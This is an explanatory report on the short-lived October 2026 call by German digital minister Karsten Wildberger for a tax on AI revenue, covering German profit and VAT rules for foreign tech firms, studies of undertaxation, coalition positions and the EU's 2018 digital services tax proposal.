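# Karsten Wildberger's call for a German AI revenue tax and the German and European digital levies before it

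## How foreign digital companies are taxed in Germany today

In October 2026 Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called for a tax on the high revenue that companies earn with artificial intelligence (AI), to pay for changes in the labour market. He backed away from the idea the same day, without having named a rate, a timetable or a tax base (the amount to which a tax rate applies). An AI revenue tax, a tax on money earned from selling or using AI in Germany, would come on top of two taxes that foreign technology companies already face there. Germany taxes the profits companies make on its territory and charges value added tax (VAT) on what its residents buy. It has no special tax on digital companies. Turki (2026), in *Big Tech zahlt immer weniger Steuern*, calls Germany the largest European market without such a levy; Britain, France, Spain, Italy and Austria each have one.

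### Taxes on profit, consumption and revenue

A profit tax applies to what remains of a company's revenue after its costs, so a company without a profit pays nothing. Trautvetter, Jirmann and Alka (2026), in *Jahrbuch Steuergerechtigkeit 2026*, the yearbook of the German tax justice network Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, give the rates of the German taxes on profit. Corporation tax is 15 percent, and a solidarity surcharge adds 0.825 percent. Most companies also pay trade tax, at a rate that each municipality sets and that averages 14 percent. The total is just under 30 percent, though corporation tax will fall in steps by five percentage points from 2028.

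VAT is a tax on consumption. The seller adds it to the price, at a standard rate of 19 percent in Germany, and pays it to the tax office. Businesses can normally reclaim the VAT on their own purchases, so the cost falls on the final consumer. The amount due does not depend on the seller's profit or loss.

A tax on gross revenue applies before a company deducts its costs, so the same rate takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower profit margins. The Taxpayers Association of Europe, which opposed such a tax, gave the example of a 3 percent rate. A company with revenue of 1,000 euros and a profit of 100 euros would owe 30 euros, or 30 percent of its profit. It could deduct the 30 euros as an expense, and ordinary profit tax of about 30 percent would then take 21 of the remaining 70 euros, bringing the total to 51 percent of profit. For a company with a profit margin *m*, the two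 taxes together take a share of profit equal to 0.30 + 0.021/*m*, which is 72 percent at a margin of 5 percent and 44 percent at a margin of 15 percent.

The difference between taxing profit and taxing revenue matters for AI companies because some have large sales and no profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of about 13 billion dollars in 2025 and an operating loss of 20.9 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to 13 bln but losses continue to mount*. A tax on the group's overall profit would have raised nothing that year, while a 3 percent tax on its worldwide revenue would have raised about 390 million dollars and increased the loss by the same amount.

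### Permanent establishment and sales through Ireland

Germany can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a permanent establishment in the country. This is a fixed place of business, such as an office or a factory, where the company carries out its core activities with some permanence, often for at least six months. A server can qualify if core business runs on it. A warehouse used only to store and deliver goods usually does not qualify, nor does an office used only for marketing. A company that sells software subscriptions online from abroad may not need a place of business in Germany. Without one, it owes no German corporation tax or trade tax, however many German customers it has.

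OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, for example, became the direct provider of ChatGPT to users in the EU on 15 February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. A subscription sold in Hamburg is therefore revenue of an Irish company. The subsidiary made a profit in 2024, according to its audited accounts (OpenAI, 2025). The group as a whole made an operating loss of 8.8 billion dollars that year. A group that loses money worldwide can still have taxable profit in the country it sells from, because where its profit appears depends on what its companies charge one another.

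The largest technology groups have German subsidiaries, which pay German profit tax like any other company. The dispute is over how much profit reaches them. International rules require companies in the same group to trade with one another at the prices independent companies would agree, and profit is supposed to follow the work done, the assets used and the risks taken. If an Irish company holds the rights to a program and a German sister company resells it, the German company pays the Irish one for the product or the licence and keeps a modest distributor's margin. The rest of the profit arises in Ireland. Software rights and patents are easy to move between countries and hard to price, since independent companies rarely trade anything comparable. Ireland's ordinary tax rate on profit is 12.5 percent. Since 2024 a global minimum tax has raised it to 15 percent for large groups, which is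 about half the German rate.

An EU directive now requires multinationals with annual revenue above 750 million euros to publish tax figures for each member state, which outsiders had to guess at until recently. The table's Microsoft figures come from the company's *Report on corporate income tax information* for the year to June 2025. Its Apple figures come from press coverage of that company's first report, in the Irish Examiner's *Filing shows Apple paid €14.6bn in taxes in Ireland* and by the news agency Bernama (2026).

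| | Microsoft, Germany | Microsoft, Ireland | Apple, Germany | Apple, Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion dollars) | 11.7 | 196.0 | 2.7 | 213.6 |
| Profit before tax (billion dollars) | 0.66 | 47.1 | 0.21 | 34.6 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.7% | 24.0% | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| Income tax for the year (billion dollars) | 0.22 | 6.6 | 0.15 (cash paid) | 4.8 |
| Employees | 3,471 | 6,654 | 4,089 | 5,575 |

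The revenue figures include sales between companies of the same group, as Deloitte explains in its guide to the directive, so the Irish totals do not measure what customers paid. The profit figures are more informative. Microsoft reported about 7.1 million dollars of profit per employee in Ireland and about 190,000 dollars per employee in Germany. PPC Land's *Microsoft's EU filing puts almost 40% of profit in tax-friendly Ireland* (2026) reports that Ireland accounted for roughly 38 percent of the group's worldwide profit and Germany for about 0.5 percent.

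Microsoft's German tax for the year came to 33 percent of its German profit, slightly more than the ordinary rate. Its German tax bill is therefore low because it reports little profit in Germany, and a higher profit tax rate would barely change the bill.

Microsoft denies that anything is wrong. In *Context on our country-by-country tax footprint*, Jeff Bullwinkel, a company lawyer, wrote that Microsoft pays what it owes in every country and that its structure reflects where people work and where "functions, assets, and risks occur". He put its income tax in the EU that year at 6.3 billion dollars, and warned against reading much into a single line for a single year. Close to nine tenths of the 6.3 billion went to Ireland. The defence may well be right in law, but Ireland has under 3 percent of Microsoft's staff, so the location of its people cannot explain much of the Irish profit. Assets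 and risks must explain most of it, above all the ownership of software rights, which a group has considerable freedom to place where it likes.

### VAT on AI services

The country where a consumer lives can charge VAT on digital services even if the seller has no permanent establishment there. For example, a German consumer pays 23.80 euros a month for a chatbot subscription with a net price of 20 euros, because German VAT adds 3.80 euros. The seller collects the VAT and pays it through the EU's one-stop scheme. It registers in one member state and files a single return there for its consumer sales across the EU, and that state passes on Germany's share. To apply the right rate, the seller needs evidence of where the customer is, such as a billing address.

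OpenAI appears to use this route. A customer posting as MP (2025) copied out an invoice in *OpenAI/ChatGPT EU OSS VAT*, a question on an accounting software forum. The invoice has an American address, a VAT number from the one-stop scheme and a note that the customer's contract is with the Irish subsidiary.

Sales to businesses fall under the reverse charge, which makes the customer account for the VAT instead of the seller. If a German manufacturer buys access to an AI model from a foreign supplier for 1 million euros, the supplier's invoice contains no VAT. The manufacturer enters 190,000 euros of VAT owed on its own return and normally deducts the same amount as VAT on a purchase, so the tax office receives nothing from the transaction. The tax office collects VAT later, when the manufacturer sells its own goods to consumers with VAT on the full price. Banks, insurers and hospitals make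 many sales free of VAT, so they can often deduct only part of the tax or none of it, and the remainder is a cost to them.

Sellers use VAT numbers to tell business customers from consumers. Have I Been Pwned, a non-EU online service, explains in its help page *Are you registered for VAT OSS and how does VAT work* that a business usually enters a valid number at checkout, and the software then leaves VAT off the invoice. OpenAI warns in *Updating billing information, Tax ID, and VAT ID* that it may remove an invalid number and charge tax.

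Germany already collects VAT on AI sales, so the complaint that foreign AI companies escape German taxation altogether is wrong. But VAT is a general tax that a German seller would charge at the same rate, and it does not apply to the foreign company's profit.

### Digital services taxes

Several European countries have responded with a digital services tax, which applies to large companies' gross revenue from certain digital services. The law assigns this revenue to countries based on where the users are. In 2018, the European Commission proposed such a tax for the whole EU. It would have taken 3 percent of revenue from online advertising, online marketplace fees and the sale of user data, according to a study for Germany's e-commerce association by Næss-Schmidt, Marquardt and Sørensen (2018).

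Any such tax needs a sourcing rule, which determines what part of a company's revenue counts as earned in a given country. Different rules can assign the same sale to different countries. For example, an Irish company might sell advertising space to a French shop and show the advertisement to people in Germany. Ireland would tax the profit if the company has no permanent establishment elsewhere. VAT would be due in France, where the business customer is. A digital services tax based on where users are would count the revenue as German.

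A government can also misjudge a tax's incidence, which is economists' term for who bears the cost, as opposed to who sends the money to the tax office. A company that owes 3 percent of its advertising revenue may accept a lower profit or raise its prices, in which case advertisers pay, and perhaps their customers too. The Commission expected companies to pass on relatively little of the tax. Næss-Schmidt and colleagues objected that the Commission had offered little evidence for the limited economic effects it predicted, though their client's members were among those who stood to pay higher fees.

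Germany could introduce a tax of this kind by itself, within the limits of EU law, which include a ban on a second general turnover tax beside VAT. A common European tax is harder to introduce because EU tax directives need unanimity, which gives each of the 27 governments a veto. Ireland has clear reasons to veto any plan to move taxing rights towards the countries where customers live. *Who pays Irish corporate tax?* (2026), from the University College Dublin project Democracy Challenged, covers 100 large American drug, medical technology and technology groups. The 35 that reported Irish tax paid about 19.9 billion euros in total, close to three fifths of the corporate tax Ireland collected in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and the drug maker Eli Lilly paid 80 percent of that 19.9 billion.

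### The evidence on undertaxation

Supporters of special digital taxes usually start by claiming that digital companies pay too little tax. The European Commission (2018) said that companies with digital business models "pay on average half the effective tax rate" of traditional ones. It put the rate at 9.5 percent for a digital company operating across borders and 23.2 percent for a traditional one.

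Those percentages come from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, which calculated what hypothetical companies with typical investments would owe under different countries' tax rules. It did not use real companies' tax payments. The digital companies faced lower rates largely because of tax reliefs that governments introduced deliberately. A company can often deduct the cost of developing software at once, but must write off a factory over years. Many countries also subsidise research through the tax system, and some charge lower rates on income from patents and software. In the same calculations, a purely domestic digital company faced a rate of 8.5 percent, against 20.9 percent for a traditional one. The cross-border gap is only slightly wider, so profit shifting cannot be its main cause.

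Critics objected to the method. ECIPE (2019), a Brussels think tank, pointed to interviews in which Christoph Spengel, who led the ZEW research, said that the study did not show the digital sector to be undertaxed. ECIPE's *Five Questions about the Digital Services Tax to Pierre Moscovici* reports that the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board faulted the Commission, two days after it published its proposals, for failing to analyse the size of the problem. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2018) compared observed figures with the modelled ones. It divided total tax payments by earnings before interest and taxes and got 29 percent for digital companies and 28 percent for traditional ones. *The proposed EU digital services tax* (2018) acknowledges that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, paid for the consultancy's study. The objection to the Commission's numbers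 is still sound, but the consultancy's ratio cannot show which country received the tax, which is the main issue for Germany.

Trautvetter and colleagues estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft made about 20 billion euros of profit in Germany in 2025 and paid 3.2 percent tax on it, or roughly 640 million euros. At the ordinary rate they would have paid nearly 6 billion. The researchers worked from annual reports, extrapolated where data were missing, removed one-off effects, and assigned profit to Germany according to its share of each group's revenue and staff. The 20 billion is therefore not profit that the companies declared in Germany, nor profit that current law would necessarily place there. This makes the common comparison with the 30 percent that German firms pay somewhat unfair, because the 30 percent applies to profit as the tax rules define it. It is still reasonable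 to ask what Germany would collect if profit were assigned by sales and staff, and the nearly 6 billion is an estimate of that. Microsoft reported 221 million dollars of German tax on 11.7 billion dollars of German revenue, which fits the general picture.

The Fair Tax Foundation, a British organisation that certifies companies for good tax conduct, published the most recent study, *The Silicon Six and their widening $300bn global tax gap* (2026). It covers the same five groups and Netflix, using their American annual filings, the new EU country reports, British company accounts and official tax rates. The six paid 16.5 percent of their worldwide profits in cash income tax from 2016 to 2025, and 12.3 percent in 2025 alone. They would have paid 316.7 billion dollars more over the decade at the headline rates of their customers' countries.

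That sum is not money owed to Europe. The headline rate doesn't account for deductions open to every company, and the Fair Tax Foundation says that much of the gap reflects lawful reliefs and that new American reliefs explain much of the recent fall. The foundation also estimates that European market countries, including Germany, missed out on about 69 billion euros over three years, a figure more relevant to the German debate. It calculates that Microsoft's subsidiaries in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands would have owed around 3.9 billion dollars in tax, instead of 0.55 billion, if they had earned the group's average margin. Whether they should earn that margin is as much a political question as an accounting one, because a distributor that owns no software would not earn it on the open market.

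All of these studies cover either digital business in general or a few very profitable groups for which AI is one business among several. None examines a company that mainly sells AI models. OpenAI's losses suggest that the argument about undertaxed profits does not currently apply to such companies, and that a tax on their revenue would need another justification.

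## What Wildberger proposed in October 2026 and how the government responded

Wildberger gave two reasons for an AI revenue tax in an interview that the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel published on 13 October 2026. He said that Germany would need money to move workers into new jobs as AI changes the labour market, and that companies that create value in Germany should pay tax there. The first reason applies whether or not AI companies make a profit, so it could justify taxing even a loss-making company such as OpenAI.

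### The Tagesspiegel interview

Wildberger said of AI that "we must tax the extremely high revenue from this technology", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, an article on the German AI website KIberblick. He said the money could finance the restructuring, adding, "that is also my approach". Cornelißen, citing the dpa-AFX news agency report *Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026), says the money would pay for retraining and for new work, for example in skilled trades or care. Wildberger apparently expected AI to displace office workers and wanted to help them move into jobs that AI cannot easily do.

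He also said that companies must pay their taxes in Germany if growth and value creation take place there. Cornelißen calls this an old digital tax question that has little to do with AI, which seems right. A rule that moved more of Microsoft's profit from Ireland to Germany would meet the demand without any tax on AI. Paying for retraining might instead mean taxing whoever gains when AI replaces workers, which could be a German insurer that closes its claims department.

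In the same interview Wildberger praised European AI companies as capable competitors, naming Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators. Cornelißen objects that an AI revenue tax would also apply to them. A threshold could exempt smaller companies, as it does in digital services taxes, but Wildberger did not mention one.

Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* reported that day that Wildberger also wanted to keep examining a basic income as a response to AI-related upheaval in the labour market. A basic income is usually a regular payment to everyone, regardless of need, and would cost far more than retraining the workers who lose their jobs.

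### The retreat

ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) had reported by 7:12 a.m. that Wildberger was calling for a tax on AI revenue. Shortly after 4 p.m., the news agency dts reported that he did not want an AI tax for the time being. "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes", he had told the broadcasters RTL and ntv.

Wildberger said Germany should let the growth come first and that this required no additional tax, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer*, which carries the dts text. He said strong growth would bring in more revenue, which the government would need, and "the other thing" could be discussed afterwards. Asked whether the state should tax the technology giants in particular, he replied, "That is a discussion we can have."

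He then asked how Germany could tax something when it did not master the value creation behind it. He believed the country had missed out on too much business, for example in platforms and payment systems, and had lost jobs and tax revenue as a result. He therefore wanted Germany to develop its own technology.

This is a weak objection to the tax, because Germany already charges VAT on foreign chatbots, and France and Austria tax the revenue of platforms that neither country built. It makes more sense as a statement of priorities. A successful German AI company would pay German tax on its whole profit, and its staff would pay German income tax and social contributions. A tax of a few percent on a foreign company's German sales would be a poor substitute for those payments.

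Wildberger went further at the Arbeitgebertag, the annual congress of German employers, where he said "We have enough taxes", according to a Handelsblatt report that Cornelißen cites. He also described the debate about his remark as a "difficult" oversimplification. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the published quotation, in which he says that "we must tax" the revenue. He did not rule out introducing a tax later.

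Wildberger returned to the subject on 24 November at an event held by the news organisation Politico. An AI tax was now a long-term option, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe*. Companies first had to use AI and generate growth, and then the government could think about "other models". He still expected AI to change occupations and still wanted the state to help people into other jobs. In October he had proposed paying for this with a new tax, but he now expected extra revenue from existing taxes, generated by growth, to cover at least part of the cost.

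At the same event, Wildberger said it was very legitimate to ask whether large digital companies, with their market power and profits, contribute enough to society. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had just proposed an EU-wide levy. Wildberger said taxes alone were not the answer and that he would ask just as forcefully what Europe needed to have such a platform of its own.

### What he left open

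Wildberger gave no rate, no tax base and no threshold below which a company would be exempt. He did not say whether only companies that sell AI would pay, or also those that earn money by using it. He said a tax might come once the growth is there, but did not say how much growth would be enough or who would decide.

Without this information, nobody can estimate the revenue. Each billion euros of taxable sales would bring in 30 million euros at 3 percent and 100 million at 10 percent. The taxable sales might be the German subscriptions and model access sold by a handful of foreign companies, or a share of the turnover of every German business that uses AI, which would be far larger.

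### Positions in the coalition

Germany's government is a coalition of the conservative CDU and CSU and the centre-left SPD. German politicians use *KI-Steuer* (AI tax) for several ideas, so two people who say they support one may have different policies in mind.

The SPD's members of parliament raised the subject almost six weeks before Wildberger did. They were due to adopt a paper on AI in the workplace at a closed meeting on 4 September 2026. According to eco (2026), the association of the German internet industry, they planned higher taxes on productivity gains from AI and on large technology companies.

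The passage that Cornelißen quotes from the adopted paper is more general. According to the passage, the state may lose wage tax if machines take over more tasks, so the welfare state needs broader funding. The paper calls for everyone in work to gradually contribute more, along with "further sources of income and value creation". The SPD group did not settle on an instrument, a rate or a tax base. It wanted to fund the welfare state in general, a much bigger task than the retraining Wildberger had in mind.

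Wildberger's clearest support within the CDU came after he had withdrawn his proposal. Karin Prien, a deputy leader of the party and the federal minister for education and family affairs, told the magazine Stern in late October that she favoured taxing AI and that Germany needed new forms of taxation, according to dpa-AFX's *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung* (2026). She argued that if AI essentially generates the value, the state must tax that value too, and that "there is no other way".

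Prien's main concern was young people. She said the returns from AI must not go to only a few people, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Prien drängt auf Besteuerung von "Künstlicher Intelligenz"*. She said young people needed a chance to buy a home, pay an affordable rent and support a family, and that politicians should talk more about what AI means for young people's careers. She also wanted to cut back the welfare state, make government more efficient and direct more money to children and teenagers. The SPD group wants new revenue to keep the welfare state funded, so the two camps could agree on a tax but disagree about how to spend the revenue.

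It is also unclear what she would tax. In the forum post *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins*, which summarises a report by the public news programme Tagesschau, SecurityDog (2026) writes that she supports a tax on AI revenue. A press release from the far-right AfD describes a tax on company profits. In the quoted parts of her interview, she mentions only value creation, which is neither revenue nor profit.

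Friedrich Merz, the chancellor and CDU leader, is critical of taxing AI, though the reports do not give his reasons. According to dts, Katherina Reiche, the CDU economics minister, has ruled the tax out so far, while SecurityDog's slightly different account is that she wants Germany to introduce AI before taxing it. In 2025, when the EU was negotiating over tariffs with the United States, she opposed culture commissioner Wolfram Weimer's platform levy. "We shouldn't be talking about more trade barriers, but fewer", she said then, as quoted in heise's *Digital tax push hit*.

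If SecurityDog's summary is accurate, Reiche and Wildberger have held almost the same position since the afternoon of 13 October, which is to use AI first and perhaps tax it later. Yet on 21 November the introduction to *Brauchen wir eine KI-Steuer?* (Jirmann and Hauser, 2026), a debate in the economics magazine Surplus, still listed Wildberger among the supporters and Reiche among the opponents. The division in the CDU seems instead to be between Prien, who wants new forms of taxation, and ministers who want to wait.

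The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil of the SPD, whose ministry normally drafts tax bills, wants to have the proposals examined, according to the same introduction. An examination commits him to very little. The coalition parties had already promised in their coalition agreement to examine a platform levy. SecurityDog's summary noted at the end of October that the coalition had no concrete plans for an AI tax.

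### Positions in the opposition

The Greens had gone further than the government on digital taxation before this debate. According to a Bundestag paper, their motion called for a national digital tax until a European or international solution took effect. They argued that a German tax would make it easier for other countries to support a common one. They also wanted the government to keep pressing for a uniform European tax on digital companies' revenue, which could eventually help fund the EU budget as one of the EU's "own resources". In early December 2026, they also proposed an AI tax.

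The AfD's deputy leader Sven Tritschler accused Prien of wanting an AI tax instead of AI innovation in a press release (Tritschler 2026, *CDU-Bildungsministerin will KI-Steuer statt KI-Innovation*). The liberal FDP, which has had no seats in the Bundestag since 2025, had already rejected the SPD's plans in early September, saying that the SPD misjudged the country's "dramatic situation", according to *FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026).

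### The argument about lost wages

The economic case for taxing AI starts with how Germany funds its welfare state. In 2026, social contributions are about 42 percent of an employee's gross wage, up to certain income ceilings, and employer and employee each pay roughly half. Cornelißen points out that companies pay no such contributions for software, so a company that automates a job saves its share of them as well as the wage.

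Local government finance depends on wages too. If a company has several sites, its trade tax is divided among the municipalities according to the wages it pays in each, so a data centre with few staff brings its municipality almost no trade tax. In July the coalition's leaders decided to change this rule for data centres, which would redistribute the tax without increasing it.

An employee who earns 4,000 euros gross a month costs the employer 58,080 euros a year, including the employer's contributions. The social insurance funds receive 20,160 euros of that. The table shows what Germany would collect if the employer replaced the employee with AI and the employer's sales stayed the same. It assumes a profit tax of 30 percent, an AI revenue tax of 3 percent (a rate that Wildberger never proposed) and an AI supplier with no permanent establishment in Germany.

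| What happens to the 58,080 euros | Profit tax | AI revenue tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer keeps all of it as profit | 17,424 | 0 | 17,424 |
| The employer keeps half and spends half on AI | 8,712 | 871 | 9,583 |
| The employer spends all of it on AI | 0 | 1,742 | 1,742 |

Even the highest total is below the 20,160 euros of lost contributions, and the state loses the employee's wage tax as well. Profit taxes fund the federal government, the states and the municipalities, not the social insurance funds. The loss is temporary if the employee finds another job at similar pay, though the state may have to pay unemployment benefit and retraining costs in the meantime. Smaller contributions also eventually mean smaller pensions to pay.

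Wildberger argues that growth will raise revenue from existing taxes. His argument is strong if German companies keep the gains from AI, but much weaker if the gains go to foreign suppliers, whose profits Germany often cannot tax.

But a tax at the usual rates could not make up the difference. If the employer spends the whole saving on AI, the rate would have to be about 35 percent to replace the lost contributions. An AI revenue tax would also apply to sales that don't eliminate jobs, so its total yield could be higher than in this example. It might pay for retraining programmes, as Wildberger wanted in October, but it could not fund the welfare state, which is what the SPD group hopes to use it for.

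Experts interviewed for the ntv article *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) similarly said that such a tax would miss the cause of the problems in social insurance. The article's headline includes the remark that it "won't save the welfare state".

### Mid-sized companies and competitiveness

The same experts warned that an AI tax would threaten the Mittelstand, Germany's small and mid-sized companies, and stifle the country's competitiveness. Janik (2026), in *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern*, said that it would make progress and productivity more expensive. In September, Oliver Süme, the chair of eco, had made a similar case against the SPD's plans, arguing that Germany had set ambitious targets for the use of AI and should not hinder companies with additional costs and bureaucracy.

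The cost to a company that uses AI depends on whose revenue is taxed. A company with sales of 20 million euros and a profit of 1 million might spend 200,000 euros a year on AI services. If a 3 percent tax applies to its AI suppliers and they pass all of it on, the company pays 6,000 euros more. If the tax applies to revenue earned by using AI, and the authorities count all of the company's sales, it owes 600,000 euros, or 60 percent of its profit.

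A 3 percent tax on suppliers would therefore do mid-sized companies little harm and would hardly change anyone's decision to use AI. The critics' warning is convincing for a tax on users, or for a rate high enough to replace lost social contributions. Wildberger did not specify who would pay or at what rate, so his critics could reasonably assume the worst.

### The objection that the tax has the wrong target

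Cornelißen's main criticism is that an AI revenue tax falls on a tool, while the problem is what happens when people lose their jobs and cannot quickly find others. Almost all software will contain an AI model in a few years, so companies and tax offices would repeatedly argue about which revenue counts. Cornelißen would prefer a levy on a company's whole value added, meaning wages plus profits.

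Julia Jirmann, a tax specialist at Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit and co-author of its yearbook, is not an ally of the industry, but she also thinks an AI tax misses the problem. She wants effective international rules against profit shifting, a tax on excess profits and a tax on billionaires. These would reach large gains from any source without anyone having to define AI. They would also take time, since other governments would have to agree to the international rules.

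Max Hauser, an editor at Surplus, replied in the same debate that an AI tax makes sense if understood as a tax on automation. SecurityDog notes that Bill Gates has long argued for taxing robots and AI on similar grounds, because companies would then have less reason to replace people with machines. Wildberger has never made this argument, and it conflicts with his wish to see companies adopt AI quickly. It is also in tension with the aim of raising money, because the more automation a tax prevents, the less it raises.

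On the day of the interview, the economist Marcel Fratzscher called for more state control and warned of a "threat to our existence", according to ntv. Such regulation might limit some of the harm from AI, but it would not fund retraining.

When a law firm replaces clerks with software, as in Cornelißen's example, part of the value it used to create moves to software companies, model developers and data centres, many of them abroad. A tax on these suppliers' sales to German customers has the advantage of reaching those with no wages or profits in Germany. A German levy on wages and profits would miss them unless the government also changed the rules that assign profits to countries.

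## The European Commission's digital services tax proposal of 2018

In September 2017 the governments of Germany, France, Italy and Spain became the first to call for an EU-wide "equalisation tax" on the turnover that digital companies generate in Europe. The European Commission responded on 21 March 2018 with two draft directives. One would have temporarily taxed digital revenue from 1 January 2020, and the other would have permanently changed the rules for taxing profit. Neither became law. Finance ministers gave up on the revenue tax in March 2019, after the German government had spent months trying to narrow and delay it.

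The digital services tax that the European Commission proposed in 2018 is the closest European model for an AI revenue tax. The proposed *Council Directive on the common system of a digital services tax* contains a rate, thresholds, a tax base and a sourcing rule, none of which Wildberger supplied. The rate would have been 3 percent of gross revenue, excluding VAT, in every member state.

### The theory that users create value

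Countries tax international profits on the principle that profits should be taxed where value is created. The Commission argued that the existing rules base this on staff and premises and leave out the users of online services. Companies use data from people's searches and clicks to target advertising. Each person who joins a marketplace or social network makes it more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. Users also upload much of the material that others come to see.

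The Commission concluded that a country should be able to tax the revenue companies earn from users there, even if those users pay nothing. Someone in Hamburg who sees an advertisement on a search engine pays nothing, but the advertiser pays the search engine to reach that person. The tax would apply to what the company earns from its users' input, not to their participation itself.

The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, questioned the justifications for the tax. The theory that users create value for digital companies has gaps, since newspaper readers also attract advertisers and a telephone network becomes more useful with every subscriber. The Commission had already argued that online users play a more active part and that some businesses could not exist in their current form without them, but this is a difference of degree.

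A bigger problem is that the draft contains no measure of what users contribute. The 3 percent rate applies to all revenue from a taxed service, including any part due to engineers, software and data centres. The Commission described the rate as a balance between raising money and sparing companies with low profit margins. The theory that users contribute value therefore determined which country could tax the revenue, but not how much tax it could charge.

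It also does not support Wildberger's first reason for a tax, the cost of moving workers into new jobs, because the theory is about what users give a company, not how its products affect employment.

### Taxed services and exclusions

The draft covered three kinds of service:

- placing advertising on a website or app and targeting it at the users there
- running a platform on which users find one another and interact, such as a marketplace or a dating site
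- selling data about users that their own online activity has generated

If one company places an advertisement on another company's website, only the company placing it would owe the tax. Otherwise the same money could be taxed twice, because the first company passes part of it on to the second.

The exclusions follow from the user-value theory. The most important one covers digital content that the operator itself supplies, and the Commission defined such content to include computer programs, apps, games, music, videos and texts. Subscriptions to a film streaming service would be exempt, while a site where users share their own videos would count as a platform. A video game would be exempt even if its users play against each other, because they mainly pay for the game. The exclusion of computer programs is an obstacle to using this model for AI subscriptions.

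The proposed tax would not apply to online shops that sell their own goods, since the Commission saw their websites as merely a means of communication. The Commission also excluded email and messaging because their users have usually already made contact with each other. Payment services, regulated financial trading venues and some crowdfunding platforms were also exempt.

A company that sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers would pay the tax only on its fees from those sellers. The tax authorities would look at the contracts and the economic facts to separate the two activities. If the company carries no significant risk of unsold stock, or the other seller sets the price, it is probably an intermediary.

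### Who would have paid

A company would owe the tax only if its worldwide revenue exceeded 750 million euros and its taxable revenue in the EU exceeded 50 million euros. For a company in a group, the thresholds would apply to the whole group's revenue. The Commission wanted to spare start-ups and reach companies large enough to benefit from network effects and to engage in aggressive tax planning.

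The first threshold counts revenue of every kind, so an industrial group with a small digital business could easily exceed it. The second is measured across the EU as a whole, so a company above both thresholds with only 100,000 euros of taxable revenue in Malta would owe Malta 3,000 euros.

The proposal included no tax-free allowance. A company with steady taxable revenue of 50 million euros a year would owe nothing, while one with 51 million would owe 1.53 million.

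The tax would have applied to both European and foreign companies. A German marketplace would have owed it on its German users, in addition to German profit tax. The Commission expected governments to let companies deduct the tax as a cost when calculating their taxable profit, even if they paid the two taxes in different countries.

### How the sourcing rule worked

The sourcing rule had to divide a company's revenue among countries without relying on where it had offices or where its customers paid. The calculation has four steps:

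1. The company adds up its revenue from one taxed service, including revenue from outside the EU.
2. It locates the users' devices by their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, or by a more accurate method if it has one.
3. It works out each country's share of the users or of the advertising displays, using a separate key for each service.
4. It multiplies its revenue by that share, and the result by 3 percent.

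| Taxed service | What the company counts in each country |
|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | Times an advertisement appeared on a device there |
| Marketplaces | Users who concluded a transaction on a device there during the year |
| Other platforms, such as dating sites | Users with an account that they opened on a device there |
| Sale of user data | Users whose data the company passed on and who generated it on a device there |

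For example, suppose a company earns 40 billion euros a year from advertising worldwide and a quarter of its ad displays appear in the EU. The rule assigns 10 billion euros to the EU. If 20 percent of the EU displays appear in Germany, 2 billion euros are taxable there and the company owes Germany 60 million euros.

The allocation keys are simple, but they are based on the numbers of users and ad displays instead of revenue. If advertisers paid twice the worldwide average to reach a German user, German displays in this example would earn about 4 billion euros, but the rule would still assign only 2 billion to Germany. The method favours countries with many users and cheap advertising over richer countries.

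The marketplace key has a similar effect, since a person who buys one book in a year counts as much as a business that sells 10,000. If a German buys from a French seller and neither trades again that year, Germany and France each get one user.

Locating users by their device also produces some odd results. An advertisement shown to a German tourist in Spain counts as displayed in Spain. Someone who opened a dating account in Vienna and then moved to Munich still counts as a user in Austria.

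As with VAT on consumer sales, companies could file one return and make one payment in any member state where they owed the tax. Each country kept the right to audit what it was due. To protect privacy, companies could collect only enough information to establish a user's country. A German auditor would therefore have depended heavily on the company's own totals, and would have needed the worldwide figures to check the German share.

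### The plan to tax profits through a "significant digital presence"

The Commission meant the revenue tax to last only until a more thorough reform. It set that reform out in the European Commission's *Rules relating to the corporate taxation of a significant digital presence* (2018), which would have widened the definition of a permanent establishment. A company would count as present in a country, even without an office or a server there, if it met any one of three conditions in a year:

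- more than 7 million euros of revenue from digital services to users in the country
- more than 100,000 users there
- more than 3,000 new contracts with business customers there

This proposal covered far more services than the revenue tax, including software and services that a computer generates automatically over the internet in response to what the customer enters. That description fits a chatbot reasonably well, though it was written more than four years before ChatGPT appeared.

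The company would then owe ordinary profit tax on what its digital presence would have earned as an independent business. Existing rules would attribute very little profit to a presence without staff, so the Commission wanted to treat the handling of users and their data as an important activity of the presence. Companies would normally split their profit between countries by factors such as research spending, marketing costs, user numbers and the amount of data collected.

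The draft did not say how to weight these factors, and the weights affect how much profit each country could tax. A company might have a profit of 1 billion euros and 10 percent of its users in Germany, but no research or marketing there. Germany could tax 100 million euros of that profit if user numbers alone decided the split, but only 25 million if they counted for a quarter. At a rate of 30 percent, the German tax would be 30 million or 7.5 million euros.

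The plan applied between member states regardless of their tax treaties with each other, so it could have reached an American group's Irish subsidiary. But it did not apply to a company resident in a non-EU country that had a tax treaty with the member state concerned, unless the two countries changed the treaty. This left a large gap, since an American company selling to Germans directly from the United States would not have been covered.

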